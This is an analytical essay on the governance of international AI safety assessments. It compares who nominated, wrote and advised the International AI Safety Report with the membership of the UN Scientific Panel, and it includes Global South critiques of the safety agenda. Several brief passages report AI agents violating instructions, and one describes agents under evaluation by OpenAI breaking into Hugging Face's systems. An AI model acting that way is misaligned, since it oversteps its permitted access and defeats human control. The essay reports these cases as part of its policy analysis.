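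There are innocent explanations, since later editions had more time for negotiation and a nominee who gets a paragraph changed has no need to register an objection. Seoighe told Silicon Republic that the experts disagreed a good deal about how soon people might lose control of AI (*‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks*, 2025). The 2025 edition acknowledges that its contributors disagree on "several questions, minor and major", but it doesn't identify who disagreed, so a reader in Jakarta can't tell whether Indonesia's nominee was among them. The secretariat already collates the panel's comments, so publishing them with the writers' replies would probably take little extra work, and would let outsiders judge which objections the writers took seriously.

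### Counting the 2026 contributors

The table uses the contributor list in the 2026 edition to compare the people who could comment on the report with the people who wrote it. It counts panel members under the country that nominated them, and advisers and writers under the country of their listed institution. It leaves out the nominees of the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, the Chair and his two planning advisers, and the secretariat. "Writers" includes the lead writers and chapter leads. Ukraine is in the Western group and Türkiye is under "all others", though either could reasonably be moved.

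| Group | National nominations to the panel | Senior advisers | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries and Israel | 13 (45%) | 20 (83%) | 30 (91%) |
| Japan, South Korea and Singapore | 3 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| China | 1 (3%) | 2 (8%) | 1 (3%) |
| All others | 12 (41%) | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| No institution listed | 0 | 0 | 2 (6%) |
| Total | 29 | 24 | 33 |

The 12 nominating countries in the last-named group are Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The group accounts for two-fifths of the national nominations, a twelfth of the senior advisers and none of the writers. Its two senior advisers are Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and Alvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile.

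The usual problem with counting by institution affects at least two advisers. Jane Munga counts under the United States because the Carnegie Endowment is in Washington, and Vidushi Marda counts in the Western group because of her post at AI Collaborative. Moving both to "all others" would raise that group to four of the 24 advisers, still far below its share of the panel. The two writers without an institution are Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, and Girish Sastry.

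No institution in the "all others" group supplied any of the 16 writers of the interim report or the 29 of the 2025 edition either, counting the lead writer. The group had three advisers in both, including Olubayo Adekanmbi, who had worked at Data Science Nigeria. He was not on the 2026 list, and no adviser from another African institution replaced him. China had two writers in each earlier version, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, but only Ng remained in 2026.

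Many of the report's advisers and writers also take part in the other bodies. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who convene IDAIS with Bengio, are senior advisers. Stephen Casper, who is in the writing group, was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Scott Singer, also in the writing group, co-wrote the Carnegie study of China's AI safety network. China's nominee to the panel is Zeng Yi. The report has real expertise on China, but it comes from a small circle of people whom foreign organisers already knew.

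The report has broadened its pool of outside reviewers more than any other group of contributors. For the interim version, Bengio excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, and the secretariat thanked five organisations for comments, all in Britain. The 2025 edition lists 33 civil society and industry reviewers, and the 2026 edition lists 48. Roughly nine of the 48 are in the "all others" group, up from about four in 2025. They include the African Centre for Technology Studies and the technology company Qhala, both in Nairobi, Digital Umuganda in Rwanda and Digital Futures Lab in India. The Nairobi researcher with the Swahili chatbot could now reach the writers through an organisation in her own city, though she would compete for their attention with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Royal Society. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 2025 reviewers, and the 2026 list includes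 none.

### Whom governments nominated

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page of July 2025 lists each panel member's job title, though it mistakenly gives South Korea's nominee, Lee Kyoung Mu of Seoul National University, the Nigerian nominee's title. Of the 33 seats, Australia's and the Philippines' were vacant. Of the 31 members, 19 worked for governments, public agencies or international organisations, and seven for universities or research institutes. The others included a Sony executive nominated by Japan and the managing director of a company called LobsterTel, nominated by Mexico.

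Some nominees are well-known AI researchers, such as Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and André de Carvalho of the University of São Paulo. Others have jobs far from AI research. Türkiye nominated its industry ministry's director general for European Union and foreign relations, the United Arab Emirates nominated an associate project manager in a government office, and the United States nominated a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. But a job title is weak evidence of what someone knows. Canada's nominee counts as an official, but she is the government's chief science adviser.

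Nominees from the Western group were more likely to work for the state than those from the "all others" group. Ten of the 13 Western nominees did, compared with five of the 11 in the other group, where Brazil, Chile and India all chose academics. But Britain or the United States loses little technical influence by having an official on the panel, because scientists from their universities also write and advise. Kenya and Nigeria both had people from government ministries on the panel, but no institution from either country was represented among the writers or advisers.

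Governments may have good reason to prefer officials, because panel members are also expected to share and promote the findings at home, and an official can get the report to a minister more easily than a professor can. But a government with only one seat then has to choose between someone who can get the report read and someone with the expertise to find mistakes in, for example, a chapter on biological weapons.

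Turnover makes the reviewing job harder. Kenya's seat went from Mary Kerema, listed as interim in May 2024, to Nusu Mwamanzi in January 2025 and back to Kerema by July. China, India and Brazil kept the same nominees throughout, which gave them time to learn the process. Both vacancies were filled by February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed 32 panel members for 32 nominating bodies. Australia's new member was Liming Zhu of CSIRO, its national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the report. Seoighe had left the panel by then.

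### How Ireland changed the text

Seoighe's second objection is the clearest case of a nominee affecting the report. He was a senior official at Research Ireland, a public research funder, and described himself to Silicon Republic as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts. He named three of them: Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University. The Irish group was particularly vocal about AI's effects on fundamental human rights. Seoighe said Ireland had objected to earlier drafts on this point and the team in Britain dealt with it in later versions.

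He also said that Leavy, an AI ethicist, joined the core writing group, but she is officially listed as a senior adviser in both full editions and is not listed as a contributor to the interim report. The Chair appoints senior advisers to guide the writers, so she still moved from outside the process to a position much closer to the text. The account of the changes comes from Seoighe alone, and he had some reason to present Ireland's part favourably. But his dissent was published eight months before the interview, which makes his account more credible.

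Nothing in the rules stops Kenya or Indonesia from doing the same. A nominee who isn't a specialist can be effective if specialists at home point out what is missing and the nominee is stubborn enough to put the complaint on the record. Ireland had several AI researchers ready to help, a research agency with time for the job, and English as a working language. A deputy director in a Kenyan ministry probably has fewer researchers to call on and less time for the job.

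No nominee from the Global South appears on the page of differing views, and none seems to have given a public account like Seoighe's. The closest thing to evidence of their influence is the report's coverage of the "AI divide", the gap between countries in their ability to develop and benefit from AI. The interim report gave it about a page. Bengio's closing note said he wanted more detail in the next version, and the 2025 edition had a section of about four pages on the divide in AI research and development. The 2026 edition has no section on the AI divide. Several nominees would have had good reason to ask for the longer discussion, but there is no evidence that any of them did, and Bengio or a writer could have thought of it unprompted.

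### The narrower scope of 2026

The 2026 edition dropped the research divide and several other subjects. Bengio and his team restricted it to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as issues that the 2025 edition addressed and the new one doesn't. The research divide and market concentration also appear in the 2025 contents list but not in the 2026 one. Together these six subjects took up about 38 of the 87 pages that the 2025 edition spent on specific risks. The 2026 edition kept the sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control, manipulation, reliability and jobs, and added sections on human autonomy and on how societies can build resilience.

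In his foreword, Bengio gave two reasons for the narrower scope: a rigorous review is especially useful where uncertainty is high, as it is at the frontier, and a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN Scientific Panel. Other researchers had already proposed a similar division of labour. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for international rules published almost a year before the narrower edition, reports that many researchers wanted Bengio's report to continue with a focus on advanced AI. It also reports a recommendation that a UN panel cover benefits as well as risks, to interest as many countries as possible.

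The reasons are sensible, but the timing was awkward. The UN General Assembly appointed its panel in the same month that the narrower report came out, so governments went for a while without either review of these subjects. The choice of subjects is also hard to follow. The report kept effects on jobs but dropped market concentration, although both depend on how capable the leading models become. Bengio, who had the authority to decide under the original rules, wrote that the change followed "extensive consultation" but did not specify whom he consulted.

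The change probably reduced what many nominees could contribute. An expert in Lagos is likely to know more than a writer at Stanford about biased outputs in Nigerian languages, or about some problems of access to computing power. The evidence on whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen comes mostly from tests that companies and the British and American institutes run on models they control. A nominee without such access has to rely on what they publish. India's technology minister wrote in his foreword to the same edition that, for the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion.

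Ireland's success also proved less secure than it had looked in 2025. Although Leavy was still a senior adviser, the 2026 edition mentions human rights, along with fairness, accountability and privacy, among the broader concerns that other assessments should consider. A nominee's objection can change one edition, but the nominee cannot prevent a later decision by the Chair on scope from removing the subject again.

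### The United States withdraws its support

The American government took part at first. It nominated Saif Khan of the Commerce Department for the interim and 2025 versions, and Abby Warren, the deputy general counsel, had replaced him by July 2025. That November the second Key Update, published as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), still described a panel from 30 countries. In February 2026 the panel came from 29 of those countries, all except the United States.

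Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He didn't establish why, and the Commerce Department didn't respond to questions. The government may have disliked something in the text, but it is at least as plausible that it was withdrawing from international bodies in general, since it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January.

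The withdrawal had little effect on who produced the report. Eleven of the 33 writers and at least nine of the 24 senior advisers worked at American institutions, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. A seat on the panel matters most to countries with no other way to take part, which are also the least able to use it. If Rwanda had withdrawn its nominee, it would have lost its only named individual and been left with just a couple of organisations among the reviewers.

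The political harm is harder to measure. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and their government can now treat the findings as somebody else's. That matters because the report is meant to give governments a shared evidence base. But supporting the report never committed a government to much. According to its disclaimer, the contents don't represent the views of the governments that supported it.

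Governments and international organisations nominated 32 people, and the Chair appointed the writers and senior advisers. Publicity for the report has blurred this distinction. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) describes the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations", and Xu's *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (2026) refers to more than 100 experts "nominated or supported" by those countries and organisations. The 2026 edition also includes the nominees among its "independent experts", although one is a director general in the Turkish industry ministry.

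### The case for letting the Chair decide

The American withdrawal is also the best argument for the design. Because no government can veto the text, the report came out on schedule even though the largest AI power refused to sign. If all 30 countries had needed to approve each sentence, American or Chinese officials could have delayed publication or traded their approval for weaker wording. At the Delhi summit, Bengio again stressed the importance of independent scientific assessment, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

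In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the UN climate panel as an inspiration. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that the panel gives governments a larger role and has been vulnerable to pressure from those that prefer low estimates of risk. The panel's pace, six main assessments in 37 years according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), is also much too slow for AI.

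The first edition shows how much speed matters. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in late January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which beat many human experts at programming and scientific reasoning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was cheaper to run. Bengio added a signed note saying that readers should interpret the report's risk assessments in light of these advances. A committee of government nominees would have struggled to agree on such a note over the New Year. Later in 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had introduced the Key Updates because even a yearly report was too slow.

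A small writing team also makes the text more coherent. The writers can use one definition of loss of control throughout and say plainly when evidence is weak. If the 32 nominating bodies had negotiated the text, it would probably have had more qualifications and fewer findings.

The British government goes too far when it claims that no government influenced the content. The Irish government's nominee, Seoighe, objected to a draft and got it changed. This influence was legitimate, because Seoighe could only persuade the writers. Britain's position is more delicate, because its officials collate the panel's comments and coordinate the edits. There is no evidence that they have favoured British views, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the comments.

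A more serious weakness is that speed and independence justify giving the Chair the last word but don't explain whom he appoints. Bengio could add writers from universities in São Paulo, Nairobi or Bangalore without giving any government a vote. The rules call for "a diversity of backgrounds" where relevant. He may have had practical reasons for his choices. The work requires people who know the latest research on advanced models, can write quickly in English and have employers willing to spare them, and such people are concentrated in the institutions he chose. But India publishes almost as much AI safety research as Britain, so it should not have been hard to find at least one suitable writer there.

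The design also depends heavily on Bengio, its Chair. He is a convener of IDAIS, has helped lead the Singapore Consensus and, as Brookings notes, co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. He is also a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI could escape human control. The rules require the report to present expert disagreement objectively, and its advisers include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is known for doubting such forecasts. Under the same rules, an adviser can argue with the Chair but can't outvote him, and only the nominees on the report's panel can have a dissent printed.

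## Open applications and regional balance: the United Nations scientific panel

Qualified people from any country could apply to join the UN Scientific Panel, and its 40 members write its reports themselves. A computer scientist in Kampala with a seat on the panel therefore has more power over its text than any government's nominee has over the International AI Safety Report. The panel and the report still share a leader, Yoshua Bengio, and a lot of evidence.

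### From open call to appointment

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 for each place. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 people, whom the General Assembly appointed for three years from 12 February 2026.

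The first criterion was outstanding expertise in AI or a related field. Guterres also had to balance disciplines, regions and sexes, include candidates from developing countries, and choose at most two people with the same nationality or affiliation. He chose 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

The process was less open than the call for applications suggests, because Guterres also had to give "due consideration" to nominations from governments. The FAQ doesn't say how many of the 40 members governments had nominated. The General Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so in practice Guterres and UN staff chose the members.

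Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc asked for more government involvement in nominations and a loose administrative link between governments and the panel. Richer countries, he writes, fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Each side had an interest in its position, since a scientist in Lusaka might need her government's help to get noticed, while a well-known Stanford professor doesn't.

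### The vote of 117 to 2

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment, which might otherwise have passed without one. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 of the 193 member states didn't vote.

The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting it reports to, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also warned the UN against trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The United States had let the founding resolution pass six months earlier. The panel summarises research and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither can regulate anything. The objection makes more sense as a worry about where a shared assessment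 might lead.

The vote did not remove the two American members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, because members serve in a personal capacity. This is an advantage over nomination by governments. When the United States withdrew from the International AI Safety Report, it lost its seat on the report's advisory panel.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said that he had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The UN lists him as managing director of Human-Centric AI at Sberbank, a narrower job than managing the bank, and as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. But Sberbank is under state control, so the concern about a conflict of interest was fair. Tech Policy Press' earlier article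 *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* had warned that the panel could lose its credibility before it published anything if selections looked political.

The panel's first report, published five months later, contains a little evidence on this point. Its section on open models mentions GigaChat, Sberbank's language model, and cites a post on the company's blog. The section also mentions projects from the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan and South Korea, so GigaChat's inclusion is not unusual. Another passage lists AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises, beside the Bletchley and Seoul summits as a place where developers, governments and scientists talk. The panel would probably not have listed AI Journey without a Russian member.

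### Who the 40 members are

The panel is the only body whose regional balance looks very different depending on whether members are counted by nationality or by workplace. The table uses the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, which gives each member's country and a short biography. The second column counts members by their first listed institution, as in the earlier counts.

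| Group | By listed nationality | By institution |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries and Israel | 16 (40%) | 23 (58%) |
| Japan, South Korea and Singapore | 3 (8%) | 3 (8%) |
| China | 2 (5%) | 2 (5%) |
| All others | 19 (48%) | 12 (30%) |

Seven people account for the difference. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal works at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada, Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Bilal Mateen of Pakistan is at PATH, a health charity based in Seattle, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia is at Microsoft.

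Several other cases are debatable. Tegawendé Bissyandé is counted under Burkina Faso, where he co-founded a research centre, but he is a professor in Luxembourg. Tuka Alhanai works at New York University Abu Dhabi, and Maria Ressa, co-founder of the Philippine news site Rappler, also teaches at Columbia. Moving all three would leave nine members in the last group. Three other members are counted under their own countries because their biographies name no employer or don't say where the employer is.

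The limit of two members per nationality clearly diversified the panel's nationalities, but it did much less to diversify where members work. At least ten members work for American universities, companies or charities, although only two are listed as Americans. Eight members come from African countries, but only Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda clearly have their main job at an African university. Some of the scientists who left would have had trouble building the same record at home. A Nigerian professor in Canada may still know a great deal about Nigeria, but her students, grants and computing power are in Canada.

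Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* claims that more than two-thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold dual nationality. The official list doesn't give second nationalities, and the claim is wrong by first nationality. It would be nearly right about where members work, since 26 of the 40 are at institutions in the first two groups. Even so, all 12 members in the last group are authors, whereas that group supplied none of the 33 writers of the International AI Safety Report.

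The nationality limit does more for fairness between countries than for cooperation between the two that build most of the strongest models. China has a twentieth of the seats, far less than its share of IDAIS signatures. However, neither Chinese member is among the five people who repeatedly attend other international meetings. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, and Song Haitao, according to his biography, links technical innovation with policy and industry.

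The members' biographies fall roughly into four fields. Twenty-two members work mainly on AI methods, data or computing systems, and eight apply AI to areas such as health, physics or coastal mapping. Four study how people interact with computers, and six study ethics, governance or AI's effects on society. The last six include a philosopher, a specialist on children's rights and the journalist Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

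Only about three of the panel's members have biographies that point to work on AI safety or alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). They are Bengio, whose organisation LawZero tries to design safer AI; Qinghua Lu of Australia's national science agency; and Maximilian Nickel of Meta. The panel needs many other specialists because it is meant to cover all of AI's effects, but the other members depend on these few for the chapters on loss of control.

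Four members work mainly for large American technology companies: Nickel, Tadesse, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the panel can escape these companies' influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested hearing from companies mainly through a separate advisory council, with a few industry-linked specialists in each working group. Of the four, only Tadesse works in the Global South. He leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, so he probably knows more about local needs than most of the panel.

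### Writing a report in six weeks

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told a UN briefing that people who had never worked together wrote it in about a month and a half. The report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) mentions one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

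Working online avoids the travel costs and visa problems predicted in Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) for meetings in Geneva and New York. But 60 meetings in three months is a heavy load for a professor with a full teaching timetable and few assistants. Three editors from the United Nations University supported the drafting, and staff of several UN agencies served as rapporteurs. The editors answer to the panel on content, and the UN can't review or approve the findings.

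Oweke reports that governments also did not want a single office, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on many agencies. However, that office now coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from other agencies.

Guterres hoped the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). The panel's preliminary report falls short of this because its full text is available only in English and French, though its summary is in all six official UN languages (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report* page).

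### What the panel found

Ressa summed up the report by saying that the pace of AI isn't slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. The panel found growing evidence that some AI agents already violate instructions, and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow them. Developers design most of the tests of their own models, so outsiders largely have to rely on the companies' goodwill.

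The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world has 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of how to govern AI. It argues that access to a chatbot doesn't close this gap, since a country can use foreign models without being able to inspect them, adapt them or influence their safeguards.

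The panel gives language far more attention than the Singapore Consensus, which has one line on multilingual safety testing. It reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local forms of misuse, such as a mobile money scam in an East African language.

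The members' expertise plausibly explains some of this. Anna Korhonen, a Finnish member at Cambridge, co-wrote the paper behind the estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems. Alhanai is the first author of another cited paper, on tests for African languages. Marivate co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. Two of the three work outside Africa, so crediting regional balance alone would be too simple. A panel chosen for knowledge of languages might have produced much the same pages.

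The report also covers most of the subjects that the International AI Safety Report stopped covering in February: bias, privacy, environmental damage, market concentration and the gap between countries in research and development. It mentions copyright only in passing. The panel admits it can't yet draw confident conclusions about economy-wide productivity, jobs, the scale of the danger from AI-assisted biological weapons, or whether existing rules work. The report leaves out military AI, as the panel's founding resolution requires.

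### How 40 people agreed

Ressa said of the negotiations that when 40 people from different backgrounds have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and bargaining. She called the result the floor of the panel's concern rather than the ceiling. She was surprised that differences between nations were not the hardest part.

The drawback of this method is that readers see only the material that was kept. The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and it does this well on economics. It presents forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with collapsing wages, and explains that experts differ mainly over how labour markets will absorb AI. It offers no comparable range of views on loss of control, although experts disagree about that too.

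The report does not show where its members disagreed. A disclaimer describes it as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point. It also affirms the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Readers therefore cannot tell whether a member disliked one footnote or rejected a whole section. Nominees to the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, can have an objection printed.

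In February, Britain asked the new members to agree on and publish a procedure for writing reports and handling differences of opinion. The founding resolution didn't specify who should set such rules. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticised the published report for leaving out how members decide on content without consensus. It also pointed out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave.

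A few passages look like products of bargaining. In one box, the panel discusses the Romanian presidential election that the country's constitutional court annulled over digital interference. It does not name the candidate, the platform or any foreign state, and it adds that experts dispute whether recent cases count as AI-enabled interference. This caution may be right while a legal dispute continues, and nothing shows who asked for it.

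The panel also went further than IDAIS or the Singapore conference on the sensitive subject of surveillance and media control. Its report warns that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, and cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated those with tighter control of the media more favourably. The report names no government as an offender. Its listed authors include members from China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, though the disclaimer lets any of them disagree in private.

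The panel can also publish shorter thematic briefs, which according to Oweke go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. In July it suggested the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as possible subjects. The first brief instead assessed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released the brief on 21 September in an "advance unedited version".

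In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had come together in a real system. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. An incident like this was a good reason to change plans. Still, the panel used its quicker, less thorough procedure for its fullest treatment of one of its most contested subjects, the one closest to Bengio's own work.

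The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* followed in November, on a subject China's representative had called a "core issue" when the panel's members were appointed. It reports that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, and that they can use tests written with native speakers to check how systems perform in their own languages.

### Why it differs from the climate panel

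The new body resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) less than its nickname, "IPCC for AI", suggests. Chatham House noted that critics and supporters alike quickly adopted the nickname. On the climate panel, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. A plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure. The process is slow, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

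The AI panel has a yearly deadline and doesn't need any government's approval. Bengio defended this at the July briefing by distinguishing truth from preferences and saying that mixing the two distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries and said that people who had seen it advised him to keep science and policy separate. An AFP journalist objected that decades of describing the climate problem hadn't solved it. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy and that scientists can still campaign as individuals.

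His argument about pressure on scientists is convincing, but line-by-line approval also gives countries with no scientist involved a way to influence the text. A small island state without an author can still challenge a sentence in the climate panel's summary. Only 37 countries have a national on the AI panel, and the other 156 UN members have no formal say over its text. They can question the co-chairs at the General Assembly and discuss the report at the Global Dialogue, but by then the panel has usually finished writing.

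Approval also commits governments to the findings. A minister whose delegation accepted a sentence about warming can't easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. The United States voted against the AI panel's appointment and approved nothing in its report, so it can easily ignore the panel's findings. However, the approval process delays the climate panel's reports by years. A compromise for AI would be to let every government comment in writing without giving any a veto.

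### The same people on several bodies

Bengio has a leading role in all four main initiatives. Other people have roles in three, but the most connected of them are not on the UN panel.

| Person | IDAIS | Singapore Consensus | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Convener | Committee member | Chair | Co-chair |
| Stuart Russell | Convener | Committee member | Senior adviser | – |
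| Andrew Yao | Convener | Committee member, 2026 | Senior adviser | – |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Convener | Committee member | Senior adviser | – |
| Teresa Ludermir | – | – | Senior adviser | Member |
| Balaraman Ravindran | – | – | India's nominee | Member |

Stephen Casper helped write both the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report. Sören Mindermann was another lead writer of the Consensus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists him as Bengio's scientific adviser while the report was being planned, and then as a consultant to Bengio's team.

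The open call brought in many people from outside this circle. Members such as Marivate, Nakatumba Nabende, Loreto Bravo of Chile and Juho Kim of South Korea work in countries absent from the first four IDAIS lists. At least three of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, have a role in the International AI Safety Report. Ludermir and Ravindran are the more encouraging cases, because one advised on that report and the other commented on it, and both became authors on the UN panel.

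Continuity has advantages. Forty strangers with a few months to produce a report needed someone who had done it before, and Bengio had led two full editions of a similar one, the International AI Safety Report. He could tell them which evidence already existed and which arguments would waste their time. That report had narrowed its scope partly to leave room for the UN panel, and such coordination is easier when one person knows both. Britain had commissioned him to lead the earlier report, but the UN panel's other members elected him. They also elected Ressa, whose main concern is what happens to a society when its information is corrupted.

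The drawback is that agreement between the bodies is weaker evidence for outsiders than it seems. Suppose two panels each have a one-in-ten chance of getting a question wrong. If they work independently, both will be wrong only about one time in a hundred. If the second relies mostly on the first's evidence, both could be wrong nearly one time in ten, so the second report adds little confidence.

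The UN panel relies to some extent on the International AI Safety Report. It cites the 2026 edition in at least seven places and lists it twice in its references, once as a website and once as a research paper. The claims it takes from that edition include that safety depends on developers' goodwill and that current AI rules are insufficient. It also cites the edition for its central theme, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too late if they wait for proof, or without good evidence if they act early. Bengio's name comes first in both references, so the connection is visible, but a minister who reads only the two summaries could easily think that two separate groups had reached the same conclusion.

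The dependence is much weaker on other subjects. The UN panel's report has nearly 400 references, and its pages on Tigrinya, farming and deepfakes of children draw on work that the other three bodies mostly don't cover. A finding that appears only there has one source but is at least new. The risk of double counting is greatest for loss of control and deception by AI systems, which all four bodies discuss and on which Bengio has strong public views.

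Tech Policy Press' *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that Bengio's focus on extreme risk shaped the panel's whole report. It points to the definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", which it says draws attention away from the people who build them. The definition does put the machine at the centre, but the criticism fits the rest of the report less well. The report repeatedly blames companies' choices, for instance calling AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable".

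Money may also connect the bodies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Publishing those disclosures, along with each member's roles in the other three bodies, would let readers judge how many independent opinions they are getting.

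## Disagreement over what AI safety should cover

Many scholars and officials from the Global South say that newcomers to AI safety, even those with seats on international panels, can end up working on questions other people chose. They argue that organisers invited them into an agenda already built around extreme risks from the most advanced models, and treated the harms AI does in their own countries as a subject for others. There is a good deal of truth in this, but people from these regions disagree about what a better agenda would contain, and some would put the extreme risks first.

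### The case against the agenda

Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. Her *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when institutions use a system. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance, a welfare system that offers no appeal, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. Orembo calls the extreme risks legitimate, but she objects that a model can pass every safety test in one country and do harm in another, because "even though the model didn't change, the relationships around it did".

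She points out that most safeguards depend on other institutions to work. When a company publishes a report on its model's faults, a British journalist may read it, a regulator may ask questions and a customer may sue. The same report may change nothing in a country with weak courts and no effective data protection authority.

Her distinction also affects who counts as an expert. If safety means knowing whether a model can deceive its testers, the experts are the people with access to the model, most of whom work in a few rich cities. A researcher in Kisumu has the advantage if safety also includes knowing why a lender's software rejects market traders. Under that broader definition, the Nairobi researcher with the Swahili chatbot would go from being marginal in the field to being fairly central.

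In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) made a similar case but tried to fit it into the existing framework. The 25 researchers wrote that the global debate had not "meaningfully integrated" African perspectives. They were most concerned about election deepfakes, dependence on foreigners for data, scarce computing power, lost jobs and environmental costs. They sorted Africa's risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the categories used in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which they called the gold standard. Six months later Bengio's team narrowed that report and no longer gave the environment and the research divide their own sections, which had been among those that best suited the African researchers' concerns.

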